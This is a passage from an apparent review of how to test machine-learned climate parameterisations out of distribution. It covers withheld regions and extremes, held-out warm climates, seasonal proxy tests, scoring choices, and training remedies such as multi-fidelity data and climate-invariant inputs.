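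A test on withheld places can therefore reveal whether a scheme depends on combinations of inputs peculiar to one region. It is limited as a test for warming, because today's planet has no region hotter than the tropics. When schemes trained on the tropics fail at the poles, they are failing in colder conditions. Training on the cooler latitudes and testing on the tropics would better represent warming, as O'Gorman and Dwyer did with the warm planet when they removed everything within 25 degrees of the equator.

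### Withheld extremes

Another option is to withhold the most unusual samples for testing, wherever they occur. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, suggest detecting these samples automatically. For a parameterisation, one could train on columns below a certain humidity and test on the moister ones. This tests how the parameterisation's output changes with humidity just beyond the training range, where many of the errors in a warmer climate arise.

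Choosing which samples to withhold by an input, such as humidity, leaves the relation between input and output intact, whereas choosing them by the output changes it. Suppose columns in a certain state produce 20 mm of rain a day half the time and 100 mm the other half, depending on details smaller than the grid. The best single prediction is 60 mm. If researchers withhold every sample with more than 50 mm, the training data contain only the 20 mm cases for this state, and even a perfect learner will predict 20. The error will look like a failure of the scheme, although the split caused it.

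Routine preprocessing can remove extreme samples without anyone noticing. Furtado and colleagues advise deleting outliers or capping them at a chosen percentile, unless the extremes are what one wants to predict. Convection schemes are usually meant to predict those extremes.

A scheme can pass this kind of test and still fail when the whole planet warms. For example, the network of Rasp and colleagues worked with a warm patch of sea but failed on a warmer planet.

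### A held-out climate

Only data from a different climate can test how a network handles changes in the whole column at once. In *CERA*, the ordinary network's R² falls from 0.72 on a random split to 0.26 in a climate 4 K warmer. In principle, some of that drop could be due to leakage inflating the first score, although the network, with only 128 units in each hidden layer, was probably too small to memorise much. Testing it on later, unused months of the training climate would show whether leakage contributed, and would take almost no extra work.

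*ClimART* (Rühling Cachay, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that includes several sets of unfamiliar conditions. The task is to imitate a Canadian climate model's radiation code, which calculates how sunlight and heat pass through a column of the atmosphere. The data include snapshots of all 8,192 columns of the model, saved every 205 hours from 1979 to 2014. Successive snapshots are more than eight days apart, and because 205 and 24 have no common factor, together they cover every hour of the day. Training data come from 1979 to 2006 and the main test data from 2007 to 2014. Three further test sets cover 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted, the pre-industrial years 1850 to 1852, and a simulated future from 2097 to 2099. The benchmark excludes 1992 and 1993 because volcanic particles were still in the air and would have affected the training data.

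The stored inputs are exactly those of the radiation code, so the change between centuries is pure covariate shift. Rühling Cachay and colleagues trained several networks on three years (1990, 1999 and 2003) to predict sunlight in skies without clouds or aerosols. These are typical errors (root mean square) for three of them:

| Network | 2007–2014 (W/m²) | 2097–2099 (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, which slides a filter along the column | 0.30 | just under 18 |
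| Graph network, which links neighbouring levels | 0.65 | about 30 |
| Fully connected | 0.70 | over 100 |

The last two networks had almost the same error in the present climate, but by the end of the century one had more than three times the error of the other, which no test on present-day data would have predicted. The errors were probably so large because the three years of training data contained very few values of greenhouse gas concentrations, so the networks' responses to them were nearly arbitrary. Training on more years would probably help. Even between 2007 and 2014, the errors of all the networks grew as the test year moved away from the training years. Rühling Cachay and colleagues point out that earlier studies could not have detected this because they had few test years or split them at random.

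According to Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, a large share of studies include no out-of-distribution test, and the others typically use three scenarios or fewer, often with the sea warmed by the same amount everywhere. A scheme may do well in one such scenario by luck. The scenarios also differ in difficulty. If storms in a warmer climate are more erratic, even a scheme trained on that climate would make larger errors, so the raw increase in error overstates the failure to extrapolate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use a relative score to separate the difficulty of the scenario from the failure to extrapolate.

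Whole-climate emulators face similar problems. Agana Navarro and colleagues tested three that map emissions directly to temperature and rainfall, including ClimaX, a foundation model (a large network first trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to a task). They trained the emulators on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2023 and on two future emission pathways with no past analogue. Rainfall errors rose by up to 8.44%, a small increase compared with the results for parameterisations. However, the errors were already three to five times those of the best emulators before any shift, so the models had little skill to lose. The baseline was a random 10% of the training period, and ClimaX's initial training had already included historical simulations from many climate models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a parameterisation would perform.

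### Choosing a model without spoiling the test

Researchers usually train several networks with different sizes, learning rates and training times, and keep the best. If they choose it by its score in the held-out climate, that climate has become part of the training.

Longer training in one climate can make predictions for a warmer one worse. Someone who monitors the error in the warmer climate can stop training when that error is lowest and report a much better score. This would be impossible in real use, because the outputs of the future climate would not be available.

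The gain is also partly luck. Let the score of network $i$ in the test climate be $s_i = r_i + e_i$, where $r_i$ would carry over to other warm climates and $e_i$ is specific to this one. Suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the scores of 20 networks have a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.09 above the mean, but only half of that lead will carry over to another warm climate. *The Challenge of Machine Learning in Space Weather Nowcasting and Forecasting* (2019) gives a strict version of the rule, under which test-set results should not be used to improve models or to decide which is better.

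Validation data from the training climate are always allowed, and they need not be a random sample. Sweet and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the training data when choosing settings and inputs. Models chosen with blocks of years, or with clusters of similar weather, reached a median R² of 0.42 on the withheld years and regions, compared with 0.37 for those chosen with random samples. Clusters of neighbouring places gave worse models than random samples did, so a harder validation split is not always better. For a parameterisation, clusters of similar columns seem the most promising, because they force each candidate to extrapolate a little.

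Another option is to choose settings in a second warm climate, at +2 K, and keep +4 K for a single final test, as long as the report says that warm outputs were used to choose the settings. Using inputs from the warm climate without the matching outputs gives the network less help. *CERA* uses them to make the network's internal description of a column similar in both climates. The strength of this adjustment was set to the largest value that did not collapse the description, and the other main setting was chosen from the training losses, so neither choice needed warm outputs. But the supplement says that the search followed "initial tests on generalization performance", so warm outputs may still have played some part.

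### What to score

A single global score can hide the failure even when the test data contain it. Suppose a scheme has an R² of −0.4 within 20 degrees of the equator, which is about a third of the Earth's surface, and 0.7 elsewhere. The scheme has no skill in the region that drives the tropical circulation, but its area-weighted average is 0.32, which suggests mediocre skill everywhere. Maps of R² by latitude and height in *CERA* showed a similar pattern. The ordinary network's scores for the conversion of vapour and cloud to rain were negative in the warm tropics.

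Scoring results by height matters as much. When Grundner and colleagues applied their tropical Atlantic networks to the whole tropics, the single-cell version had an average R² of −0.88 below 15 km. It scored 0.72 between 6 and 12 km, so other heights pulled the average down. Among the schemes that Yu and colleagues compared, a heavily tuned fully connected network was best in the lower levels, but four others did better higher up.

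R² can be misleading at heights where the predicted quantity barely varies. Above 19 km there is almost no cloud, and most of Grundner and colleagues' networks had a strongly negative R² there despite tiny errors. *CERA* leaves out regions with less than 1% of the average variance. Yu and colleagues report the average absolute error for moistening and snowfall instead of a global R². They also weight each level by its mass of air and convert heating and moistening to W/m², so that errors in different variables can be compared.

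Rainfall needs a score for its extremes, because R² tolerates a scheme that smooths them away. For a network that perfectly predicts the average outcome for each input,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}) = R^2 \operatorname{Var}(y),$$

so at an R² of 0.72 the predictions have only about 85% of the true spread, measured by the standard deviation. The networks in *CERA* slightly underestimated how often rain exceeded 100 mm per day in the training climate, which fits this. At +4 K the ordinary network erred the other way and produced far too many events above 200 mm per day. A network given relative humidity and buoyancy had a much better R² there, 0.46, but predicted too little average and extreme rain throughout the tropics. Comparing the frequency of each rain rate, and the 99.9th percentile at each latitude, brought out both errors. These comparisons do not check whether the rain fell in the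 right columns, so they cannot replace R².

Finally, researchers should train the same network several times from different random starting values, or seeds. The copies agree where training data are plentiful, but beyond the data each one extrapolates from whatever slopes it learned. Grundner and colleagues' tropical networks agreed to within 1% on average cloud cover across the tropics, but over the Southern Ocean and Antarctica, two networks of the same design produced entirely different cloud profiles. *CERA* used five seeds, and the ordinary network's scores varied so widely in the warm climate that a study with one seed could have reported either a moderate or a severe loss of skill.

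Disagreement between copies of a scheme trained from different random seeds is good evidence that their predictions are unreliable, but the copies can also agree on a wrong answer. Random forests all level off at the edge of their training data, so the copies would agree closely on a rain rate that is too low.

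## Can the seasons of today's climate stand in for a future climate?

A held-out warm climate is a demanding test, but someone has to simulate it first, and it covers only one of many possible futures. In May 2026, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues proposed a test that uses the seasons instead, so it needs no new simulation. Researchers train a scheme on winter columns from one latitude band, such as 30 to 60°N, and test it on spring, summer and autumn columns from the same band. Staying within one band matters because December is summer in the southern hemisphere, so December training data from the whole globe would include plenty of warm summer air.

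The test is useful only if designs that work in a new season also tend to work in a new climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues support this link with an argument from climate science and an experiment with 200 small networks.

### The argument from emergent constraints

Conventional climate models disagree about the future, and nobody can yet check their projections against observations. Climate scientists therefore compare many models to find a quantity $X$ that is observable today and correlates with a future quantity $Y$, so that $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$ with a small error $\varepsilon$. Measuring $X$ in the real world then narrows the range of plausible values for $Y$. They call this an emergent constraint because the relation $f$ appears only when they compare many models.

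Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, illustrate the idea with snow. When snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and amplifies the warming. Models differ almost threefold in the strength of this feedback. It also operates every spring, and models in which it is strong in spring also have a strong feedback under climate change. Satellite measurements of the spring feedback can therefore be used to identify the more believable models.

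The review also derives when seasons should be informative. Suppose a quantity $V$ takes a time $\tau$ to adjust to a condition $z$, which swings with the seasons at angular frequency $\omega$. If $a_V$ and $a_z$ are the sizes of the two swings, a lasting change of one unit in $z$ eventually changes $V$ by

$$\xi = \frac{a_V}{a_z}\sqrt{1 + \omega^2\tau^2}.$$

For a process that adjusts within a day, as convection roughly does, the square root is 1.00015, and the seasonal swing gives the long-term response almost exactly. The square root rises to about 63 for a store of carbon that takes ten years to adjust, so the seasonal swing alone would badly understate the response. This simple linear model supports using the seasons for the fast processes that atmospheric schemes represent.

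The record of emergent constraints is mixed, however. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, applied 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂, to a newer generation of models. One of the 11 used the seasonal response of clouds to sea temperature. Nearly all the relations were weaker in the newer models, and the ranges of warming they allowed widened by 51% on average. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* reports that the seasonal snow relation was as strong in the newer models as in the older ones. The seasonal test of a scheme is closer to the snow relation, which links one process to the same process in another climate, whereas climate sensitivity depends on many processes.

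But the analogy with emergent constraints is loose in two respects. First, climate models share much of their physics, so a single relation $f$ can hold across all of them. Neural networks have no such shared physics, and even two networks of the same design can disagree outside their training data. Second, an emergent constraint is used to assess a finished model that has run through every season, whereas the seasonal test retrains the scheme on part of the year. The test result therefore applies to a type of network and its training method, not to the particular network that will later run in a climate model.

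### Measuring how far conditions have moved

To compare a change of season with a change of climate, one needs a measure of the difference between two sets of conditions. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues mainly use the energy distance. For two distributions $F$ and $G$ it is

$$ED(F, G) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $G$. The first term measures how far apart samples from different groups typically are, and the other two subtract the spread within each group. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

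A given warming produces a larger energy distance where temperatures vary little, as in the tropics. If one group consists of two temperatures, 20 and 22 °C, and the other of 23 and 25 °C, the four differences between the groups are 3, 5, 1 and 3, with a mean of 3. Two independent draws from the same group differ by 0 or 2 with equal chance, so by 1 on average. The energy distance is twice the mean difference between the groups minus the mean difference within each, which is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. If the groups are more variable but the shift is still 3 °C, as with 16 and 26 °C against 19 and 29 °C, the mean difference is 6.5 between the groups and 5 within each, and the energy distance falls to 3. With several variables, one first puts them on a common scale and then uses the straight-line distance between samples.

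Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used this measure to compare later periods with 1979–1988 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They used four variables: air temperature near the surface, the height at which the pressure drops to 500 hPa, the total water vapour in the air column and the logarithm of rainfall. They averaged each variable over the globe, which gave four numbers per month. To test whether a later period differed from the first by more than chance, they pooled the months of both periods, split them at random 1,000 times and counted how often a random split gave a distance at least as large as the real one. This share, the p-value, fell for periods further in time from the first, and two other distance measures gave the same trend.

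The climate has almost certainly shifted, but this test is less informative about the inputs of a parameterisation. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not its size. Shuffling treats months as independent, but an El Niño can affect a whole year of them, so the p-values are probably too small. A global mean averages out most of the weather, which makes a small warming stand out, but a parameterisation works on single columns. Outside the tropics, their temperatures can change by more in a week than the climate has since 1979.

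### Two hundred networks trained both ways

The experiment that links seasons to climate change used the same reconstruction. Each network predicted the logarithm of a month's rainfall at one grid point from three inputs: temperature, the 500 hPa height and total vapour. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues drew 200 designs at random, with two to six layers of 64 to 1,024 units and various training settings. They trained each design in two ways in each of four regions, the tropics and the mid-latitudes of both hemispheres:

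- on one season from all years between 1979 and 2025, with the opposite season as the test
- on all months of 1979 to 1988, with all months of 2019 to 2025 as the test

After discarding designs that had failed to fit their training data, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared the remaining designs' errors in the unfamiliar season and in the later decades. In three of the four regions, designs with a smaller error in the unfamiliar season also had a significantly smaller error in the later decades. They attribute the unreliable link elsewhere to weak climate change. If the later decades affect all the designs almost equally, the designs' ranking is mostly noise. A conference poster by Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner, *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, likewise describes the hypothesis as "only true if climate change signal is strong".

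The link may partly reflect something simpler than an ability to extrapolate. Let the seasonal error of a design be $q + u$ and its error across the decades $q + w$, where $q$ measures how badly the design predicts rainfall under any conditions. If $u$ and $w$ are unrelated to each other and to $q$, the two errors are still correlated, with a coefficient of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\sqrt{\left(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(u)\right)\left(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(w)\right)}}.$$

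In that case, an ordinary test on unused months from the 1980s might have ranked the designs just as well. The two explanations could be separated by checking whether seasonal error still predicts later error among designs with the same error on the ordinary test. Discarding failed designs helps, but this removed only those in the worst tenth on either training set.

The planet warmed by less than 1 K between the two periods, so the experiment supports a link only to a much milder change than the 4 K of most held-out climates. The direction of the seasonal test also matters, because warming resembles a step from a cool season to a warm one. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues ran the test in both directions, but their text and figure captions contradict each other about which plots show which direction.

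### Separating a hard season from a failure to extrapolate

Some seasons are harder to predict than others, and the same is true of climates. Suppose a scheme trained on winter has an average error of 1.0 in winter and 3.0 in summer. If the same design trained on summer has an error of 2.5 in summer, then 1.5 of the 2.0 increase comes from erratic summer storms, and only 0.5 comes from training on winter instead of summer.

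Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore divide the first summer error by the second. If $f_i$ is a network trained on season $i$, $X_j$ the test data from season $j$ and $L$ the average error, the relative error is

$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{L(f_i(X_j))}{L(f_j(X_j))}.$$

In the example the ratio is 3.0/2.5 = 1.2, so training on the wrong season made the error 20% larger. They average the logarithm of this ratio so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. Both networks learned from roughly the same amount of data, so the ratio also removes most of the penalty for training on only a quarter of the year.

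The relative error has to appear next to the ordinary error, because a scheme can have a low relative error and still be poor. A scheme that always predicts zero has the same error whatever its training season, so its relative error is a perfect 1. In the same paper's experiment with separate networks for each physical regime, a simple formula was the most robust method but the least accurate in its training season.

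### The test applied to ClimSim

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used this score to test real parameterisations on the ClimSim version with 384 columns and real geography. They compared seven designs: the five best from the Kaggle competition, a U-Net (a convolutional network that works at several resolutions) that had been the leading design before the competition, and a simple network with one hidden layer. Each received 1,399 inputs and predicted 308 outputs. They trained every design on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random seeds, which gave 7 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 336 networks. They then tested each network on the three other seasons, which gave 1,008 results.

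Stanley-Clamp and colleagues set the top 15 of ClimSim's 60 levels to zero because the upper atmosphere had not settled by the end of the discarded first month and kept drifting from year to year. Without this step, the test years would have differed from the training years for reasons unrelated to season.

The relative error tended to grow with the energy distance between the seasons in every region and for every design. The correlation between the distance and the logarithm of the relative error was 0.34 for the U-Net and 0.54 for the most affected design, an encoder-decoder network that placed fifth in the competition. The correlation was weaker for heating, moistening and cloud changes (0.32) than for surface radiation (0.51) or for rain, snow and wind (0.54). The designs received relative humidity instead of the amount of vapour, so humidity values larger than any in the training data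 do not fully explain the growth in error.

Distance explains only part of the loss. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variance in the logarithm of the relative error, and one of 0.34 for about 12%. Most of the correlations are nominally highly significant, but the results are not independent. The energy distance between two seasons is the same in both directions, so each region has six distances and the whole experiment only 24. Hundreds of networks were tested at the same 24 distances.

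Some results did not follow the trend. For surface radiation, networks trained on winter did better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from winter by energy distance. The heat radiation that reaches the ground depends mainly on the temperature and humidity of the air above it. Early spring is still cold and dry like winter, while autumn keeps some of summer's warmth and moisture. Networks trained on summer also did better in spring than in autumn, because spring sunlight is more like summer's. A distance computed over all inputs can therefore be misleading when an output depends mainly on a few of them.

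In other cases the relative error was below 1, meaning that the network trained on a different season did better than the one trained on the season being predicted. This happened mostly for changes in cloud water and ice in the lower atmosphere. These changes had a wider range in autumn, which covered nearly all of summer's range, so autumn was the better training season even for predicting summer.

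### From a new season to a warmer world

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that "no current emulator has learned a sufficiently good approximation" of the physics to work beyond its training data, where "emulator" means a parameterisation. This is a strong conclusion to draw from tests on one season at a time, and at least one result counts against it. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports that Han and colleagues trained a network only on simulations with present-day sea temperatures, then ran it stably for a decade with the sea 4 K warmer. The run had real continents and reproduced the changes in circulation and extreme rain.

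The two results are compatible, because Han and colleagues' network was not limited to training data from a single season. A scheme trained on whole years at 45°N sees both January and July columns, and a July column may well resemble a June column in a warmer climate. The seasonal test is designed to remove this overlap. The relative error corrects for the smaller amount of data but not for the narrower range of conditions, so in the mid-latitudes the test probably exaggerates how much accuracy a scheme trained on all seasons would lose under warming.

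When the training data cover only part of a year, a seasonal test also shows how a scheme will perform in today's climate. Corrections learned from only 40 days, for example, will meet unfamiliar seasons in their first year of use. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* follows earlier work by the same researchers, which learned corrections to a coarse model from 40-day simulations on a 3 km grid. The later paper uses a full-year simulation to train and test the corrections across the annual cycle.

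In the tropics, the test is more likely to be too easy. Near the equator, the sea surface temperature often varies by only 2 or 3 K over the year, less than the 4 K of warming in the usual warm climate, so a scheme trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one has to extrapolate only a little. Training on the full year adds the warmest months, but no season in today's tropics has the hot columns that were missing from the training data of O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest.

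Seasonal tests also miss the direct effect of CO₂, because its concentration changes only slightly over a year. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues' inputs include ozone, methane and nitrous oxide, but not CO₂. A design could pass every seasonal test and still produce the wrong radiative heating once the CO₂ concentration doubles.

Conversely, seasons change some things that greenhouse warming does not. The height of the sun and the length of the day differ greatly between June and December, but on any given date they will be almost the same in 2090 as now. A network trained on winter may therefore fail in summer because it has never received such strong sunlight as an input, which has little to do with climate change. Scoring the network's predictions of convective heating and moistening separately from its predictions of sunlight at the surface would reduce this problem.

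The biggest gap is between the two experiments, because the 200 networks predicted monthly rainfall from three numbers, while the ClimSim schemes predict how a whole column changes within minutes. The rainfall inputs also leave out vertical motion, so a winter front and a summer thunderstorm can share the same inputs and produce different amounts of rain. The relation between inputs and rainfall then changes with the season, whereas a parameterisation with full vertical profiles should be less affected. The rainfall results therefore cannot establish how well seasonal tests rank parameterisations. Finding out would require training the seven ClimSim designs on present-day years, testing them in a warm simulation, and comparing their ranking there with the seasonal one.

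Stanley-Clamp and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list the restriction to one process and one time step as a limitation, and say it is unclear how far the result applies to other processes and time steps. They also accept that energy distance can hide relevant shifts. In defence of the method, they point to the theoretical support from emergent constraints and to the resources needed to run warm-climate simulations instead. A handful of these simulations cannot cover the range of possible futures, and may not include the shift that a scheme will eventually encounter.

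They also offer a check on when to trust the seasonal proxy. They divide each design's error in the changed climate by its error on the training data, and the proxy should work only if this ratio differs enough between designs. The check was easy in the rainfall experiment because the observations for 2019 to 2025 already exist. For a parameterisation in a much warmer climate, it would require outputs from that climate, and a researcher who had those could test the scheme on them directly.

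## Which training data and inputs help a scheme hold up in a warmer climate?

The most direct remedy is to include data from a warmer climate in training, which was enough to make the network of Rasp and colleagues work at 4 K of warming. This requires a detailed simulation of the warm climate, and the scheme inherits any errors in that simulation. Other remedies use a warm simulation that needs less computation, or change the inputs so that a warm column looks more like a present-day one. Most of the evidence for these other remedies comes from offline tests, and a scheme that does well offline may still perform poorly in a coupled run.

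### Detailed simulations of several climates

Training on several climates also works in a model with continents and seasons. Modellers ran a global model on a 25 km grid for two years in each of four climates, with the sea at today's temperatures, 4 K cooler, 4 K warmer and 8 K warmer. They then ran the same model on a 200 km grid while steadily pulling its temperature, humidity and winds towards the fine-grid values. The pull has to be strongest where the coarse model drifts fastest, so it measures the coarse model's error. A neural network trained on all four climates learned to predict these corrections for temperature and humidity from the state of the atmospheric column.

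These corrections were noisy, with an offline R² of only 0.2 to 0.3 even in the best-predicted parts of the atmosphere. Even so, using them with a second learned scheme for the radiation reaching the ground reduced errors in five-year coupled runs. Errors in the pattern of rain over land fell by 8 to 28%, depending on the climate, and errors in land temperature fell by 19 to 25%. Rain over the sea did not improve, and the simulated differences between the climates, which a projection has to get right, generally did not improve either.

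All these runs used climates from the training data. They are good evidence that one network can work across a wide range of climates, but none of them tested it in an intermediate climate such as +2 K.

Available computing power also limited the quality of the training data. A 3 km grid represents storms much better than a 25 km grid, but simulating several years in four climates at 3 km would have required too much computation. At 25 km, the reference model still relied on a hand-written convection scheme, so the network learned how a warm atmosphere behaves partly from another parameterisation.

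A scheme trained this way should be reliable only if the future climate falls within the range of its training climates. Uniform sea warming is only part of what may change, and all four simulations had the same CO₂ concentration and sea ice. A future with twice the CO₂, or with strong warming in one ocean basin and little in another, could produce conditions absent from the training data even if the average warming stayed well below 8 K.

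### Accurate data from today, cheap data from a warmer world

Conventional climate models can supply training data from warmer climates with far less computing than superparameterised ones. In *Multi-fidelity climate model parameterization for better generalization and extrapolation*, Bhouri, Peng and colleagues (2023) combined data from both kinds of model. The more accurate data came from three months of superparameterised simulation of the present climate, February to April. The rest came from a full year of the conventional version of the same model, with the sea 8 K warmer. They tested the result on a full year of superparameterised simulation at +4 K, which was in neither training set.

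The scheme consists of two networks in a row. The first, $f$, predicts the conventional model's heating and moistening from the state of the column. The second, $g$, converts this prediction into the heating and moistening of the superparameterised model. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_L}\sum_{i}\left(y_{L,i} - f(x_{L,i})\right)^2 + \frac{1}{N_H}\sum_{i}\left(y_{H,i} - g(f(x_{H,i}))\right)^2,$$

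where $L$ marks the cheap warm data and $H$ the accurate present-day data. Both networks have to learn at the same time. When Bhouri and colleagues trained $f$ first and $g$ afterwards, they got nearly the same scheme as from the accurate data alone. The final version averages 128 such pairs, each with different random starting values and a different 80% of the data.

In the +4 K test year, humidity averaged about two standard deviations above its mean in the present-day training data, and its spread was 2.8 times as large. The average heating rate was almost unchanged, and its spread was only 1.2 times as large. These differences suggest why the design can work. The first network must handle the large shift in humidity, but its training data included even warmer columns. The second was trained only on the present climate, but its inputs are heating and moistening rates, which probably shift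 much less.

Of the schemes tested at +4 K, only the combined one had a positive R² for heating at every level, with an average of 0.62. For moistening, its R² averaged 0.73 between 250 and 750 hPa, where most clouds form. Nearer the surface it fell to 0.36 at 897 hPa and 0.32 at 937 hPa, although every other scheme failed there. At the lowest level its R² was 0.71, and networks trained only on the accurate present-day data did even better.

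Bhouri and colleagues also tested the first network alone. Its training targets came only from the conventional model, although the joint training also passed present-day superparameterised columns through it. Through most of the depth of the atmosphere, it outperformed the networks trained only on accurate present-day data. Apparently, including a warm climate in the training data helped more than using accurate data from the present one. But part of this advantage may be unrelated to warming, because the accurate data covered three months and the conventional model's data covered a full year. The networks trained on accurate data were therefore also tested on seasons missing from their training data. Comparing the first network with one trained on a full year of accurate present-day data would separate the two effects.

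The scores are also higher than they would be for single time steps, because Bhouri and colleagues calculated them from daily averages. Suppose a scheme predicts 40% of the variance in hourly values, the predictable part stays constant through the day, and the rest is independent noise. Averaging 24 hourly values divides the variance of the noise by 24, which raises R² from 0.40 to 0.94. Real errors persist from hour to hour, so averaging raises real scores by less, but still by enough that 0.73 is not comparable with scores for instantaneous values.

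The method depends on the relationship between the conventional scheme's output and the superparameterised model's output being the same in both climates. It would fail if the conventional scheme's errors changed with warming, for instance if storms began to organise in a way that the scheme cannot represent. The second network could not correct these errors, because it receives only the first network's output, not the column itself. Two columns that the conventional scheme treats alike therefore get the same final prediction, even if they behave differently in the superparameterised model.

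### Inputs that change less as the climate warms

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* takes a different approach and replaces the inputs that shift most with quantities that stay nearly the same. The network then needs no warm data for training. The first replacement is relative humidity for the amount of vapour:

$$\mathrm{RH} \approx \frac{R_v}{R_d}\,\frac{p\,q}{e_{\text{sat}}(T)},$$

where $p$ is pressure, $q$ the amount of vapour per kilogram of air, $e_{\text{sat}}$ the saturation vapour pressure, and $R_v/R_d \approx 1.61$ the ratio of the gas constants of vapour and dry air. Air at 304 K with 23 g/kg, for example, has the same relative humidity as present-day air at 300 K with 18 g/kg, so its value is common in the training data.

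Temperature is harder to replace. Subtracting the temperature near the surface from the temperature at each level works well low down, but air near the tropopause stays at almost the same temperature as the climate warms, so the subtraction creates a new shift there. The chosen replacement is plume buoyancy, the upward acceleration that air from near the surface would feel if it rose to a given level without mixing with its surroundings. The calculation uses moist static energy, which adds up the heat in the air, the latent heat in its vapour and the energy of its height. Rising air roughly conserves this sum. With $q_s$ and $T_s$ for the humidity and temperature near the surface, the buoyancy at a level with temperature $T$ and height $z$ is

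$$B = \frac{g}{T}\cdot\frac{\left(L_v q_s + c_p T_s\right) - \left(L_v q_{\text{sat}} + c_p T + gz\right)}{\kappa\, c_p}, \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{L_v^2\, q_{\text{sat}}}{R_v c_p T^2},$$

where $q_{\text{sat}}$ is the saturation humidity at that level, $L_v$ the latent heat of vaporisation, $c_p$ the heat capacity of air and $g$ gravity. The second fraction is the temperature difference between the rising air and its surroundings.

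In a tropical example, surface air is at 300 K with 18 g/kg of water vapour, and the air at 500 hPa, about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere, is at 268 K. Surface air that rises to 500 hPa arrives about 3.6 K warmer than its surroundings, so its buoyancy $B$ is about 0.13 m/s². If the surface warms by 4 K at constant relative humidity and the air at 500 hPa warms by 6.5 K (the tropics warm more aloft than at the surface), $B$ falls to about 0.11 m/s². The warming takes the temperature at 500 hPa far outside its usual tropical range, but a buoyancy of 0.11 m/s² is not unusual.

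The third replacement concerns the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. Evaporation depends roughly on the wind and on how far the air is from saturation. That gap, the saturation deficit, grows by more than a quarter in the 4 K example, even though relative humidity stays the same. Dividing the flux by the deficit,

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{LHF}} = \frac{\mathrm{LHF}}{L_v \max\left\{10^{-4},\; q_{\text{sat}}(T_s) - q_s\right\}},$$

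leaves a quantity that mainly reflects the wind, which changes less with warming. The lower limit of $10^{-4}$ avoids division by zero in saturated air.

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* measures the remaining shifts with the Hellinger distance, which is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions that do not overlap. Two of the three models are superparameterised, one with an ocean-covered planet and one with continents. For both, the table compares the climates at −4 K and +4 K. The third model, SAM, simulates an ocean-covered planet on a 12 km grid, and the two climates compared are only 4 K apart.

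| Input | Ocean planet, 8 K | Planet with continents, 8 K | SAM, 4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of vapour, 600 hPa | 35.1% | 29.5% | 22.1% |
| Relative humidity, 600 hPa | 8.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Temperature, 850 hPa | 64.3% | 37.3% | 51.9% |
| Plume buoyancy, 850 hPa | 14.7% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Temperature, 150 hPa | 33.5% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Plume buoyancy, 150 hPa | 42.2% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | 12.5% | not used |
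| Rescaled latent heat flux | 9.9% | 14.0% | not used |

The shifts in the lower atmosphere shrink to a quarter or less of their original size. But in the upper atmosphere of the ocean planet, buoyancy shifts more than temperature does. Rescaling the heat flux does not help on the planet with continents, because evaporation from land does not follow the saturation curve.

A small shift in an input's distribution between climates is only a rough guide to whether that input is a good choice. Dividing the heat flux by humidity instead of the deficit gave smaller distances between climates in both superparameterised models but worse predictions. These distances are also calculated for one input at a time, so they can miss new combinations of familiar values. The researchers therefore ranked the candidate inputs by how well networks trained at −4 K predicted the 0 K climate on the ocean planet,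 and kept the +4 K simulations for the final test. This means that some outputs from a climate warmer than the training climate influenced the design, but outputs from the +4 K test climate did not.

### How much the rescaled inputs help

The final test in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* compared networks of the same size with original and rescaled inputs. The table gives their mean squared errors in W² m⁻⁴:

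| Training data | Test data | Original inputs | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean planet, −4 K | Ocean planet, +4 K | 2,167 | 422 |
| Planet with continents, −4 K | Planet with continents, +4 K | 709 | 292 |
| Ocean planet, +4 K | Ocean planet, −4 K | 386 | 199 |
| Ocean planet, −4 K | Planet with continents, −4 K | 1,098 | 297 |
| Planet with continents, −4 K | Ocean planet, −4 K | 247 | 312 |

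When trained directly on the +4 K ocean planet, a network with the original inputs had an error of 362 there. The network with rescaled inputs came within 17% of that error without training on any warm data. Its error on the cold planet, the training climate, was no worse than before rescaling. In SAM, rescaling also greatly improved R² for heating at 500 hPa in the warm tropics.

Relative humidity helped most, cutting errors in the warm tropics of the ocean planet by a factor of 5 to 10 on its own. Buoyancy reduced them further, and the rescaled heat flux helped with everything except heating by sunlight. In early experiments, replacing temperature alone seemed to do harm, and it helped only after humidity was replaced too. Testing candidate inputs one at a time could therefore easily lead someone to discard a useful one.

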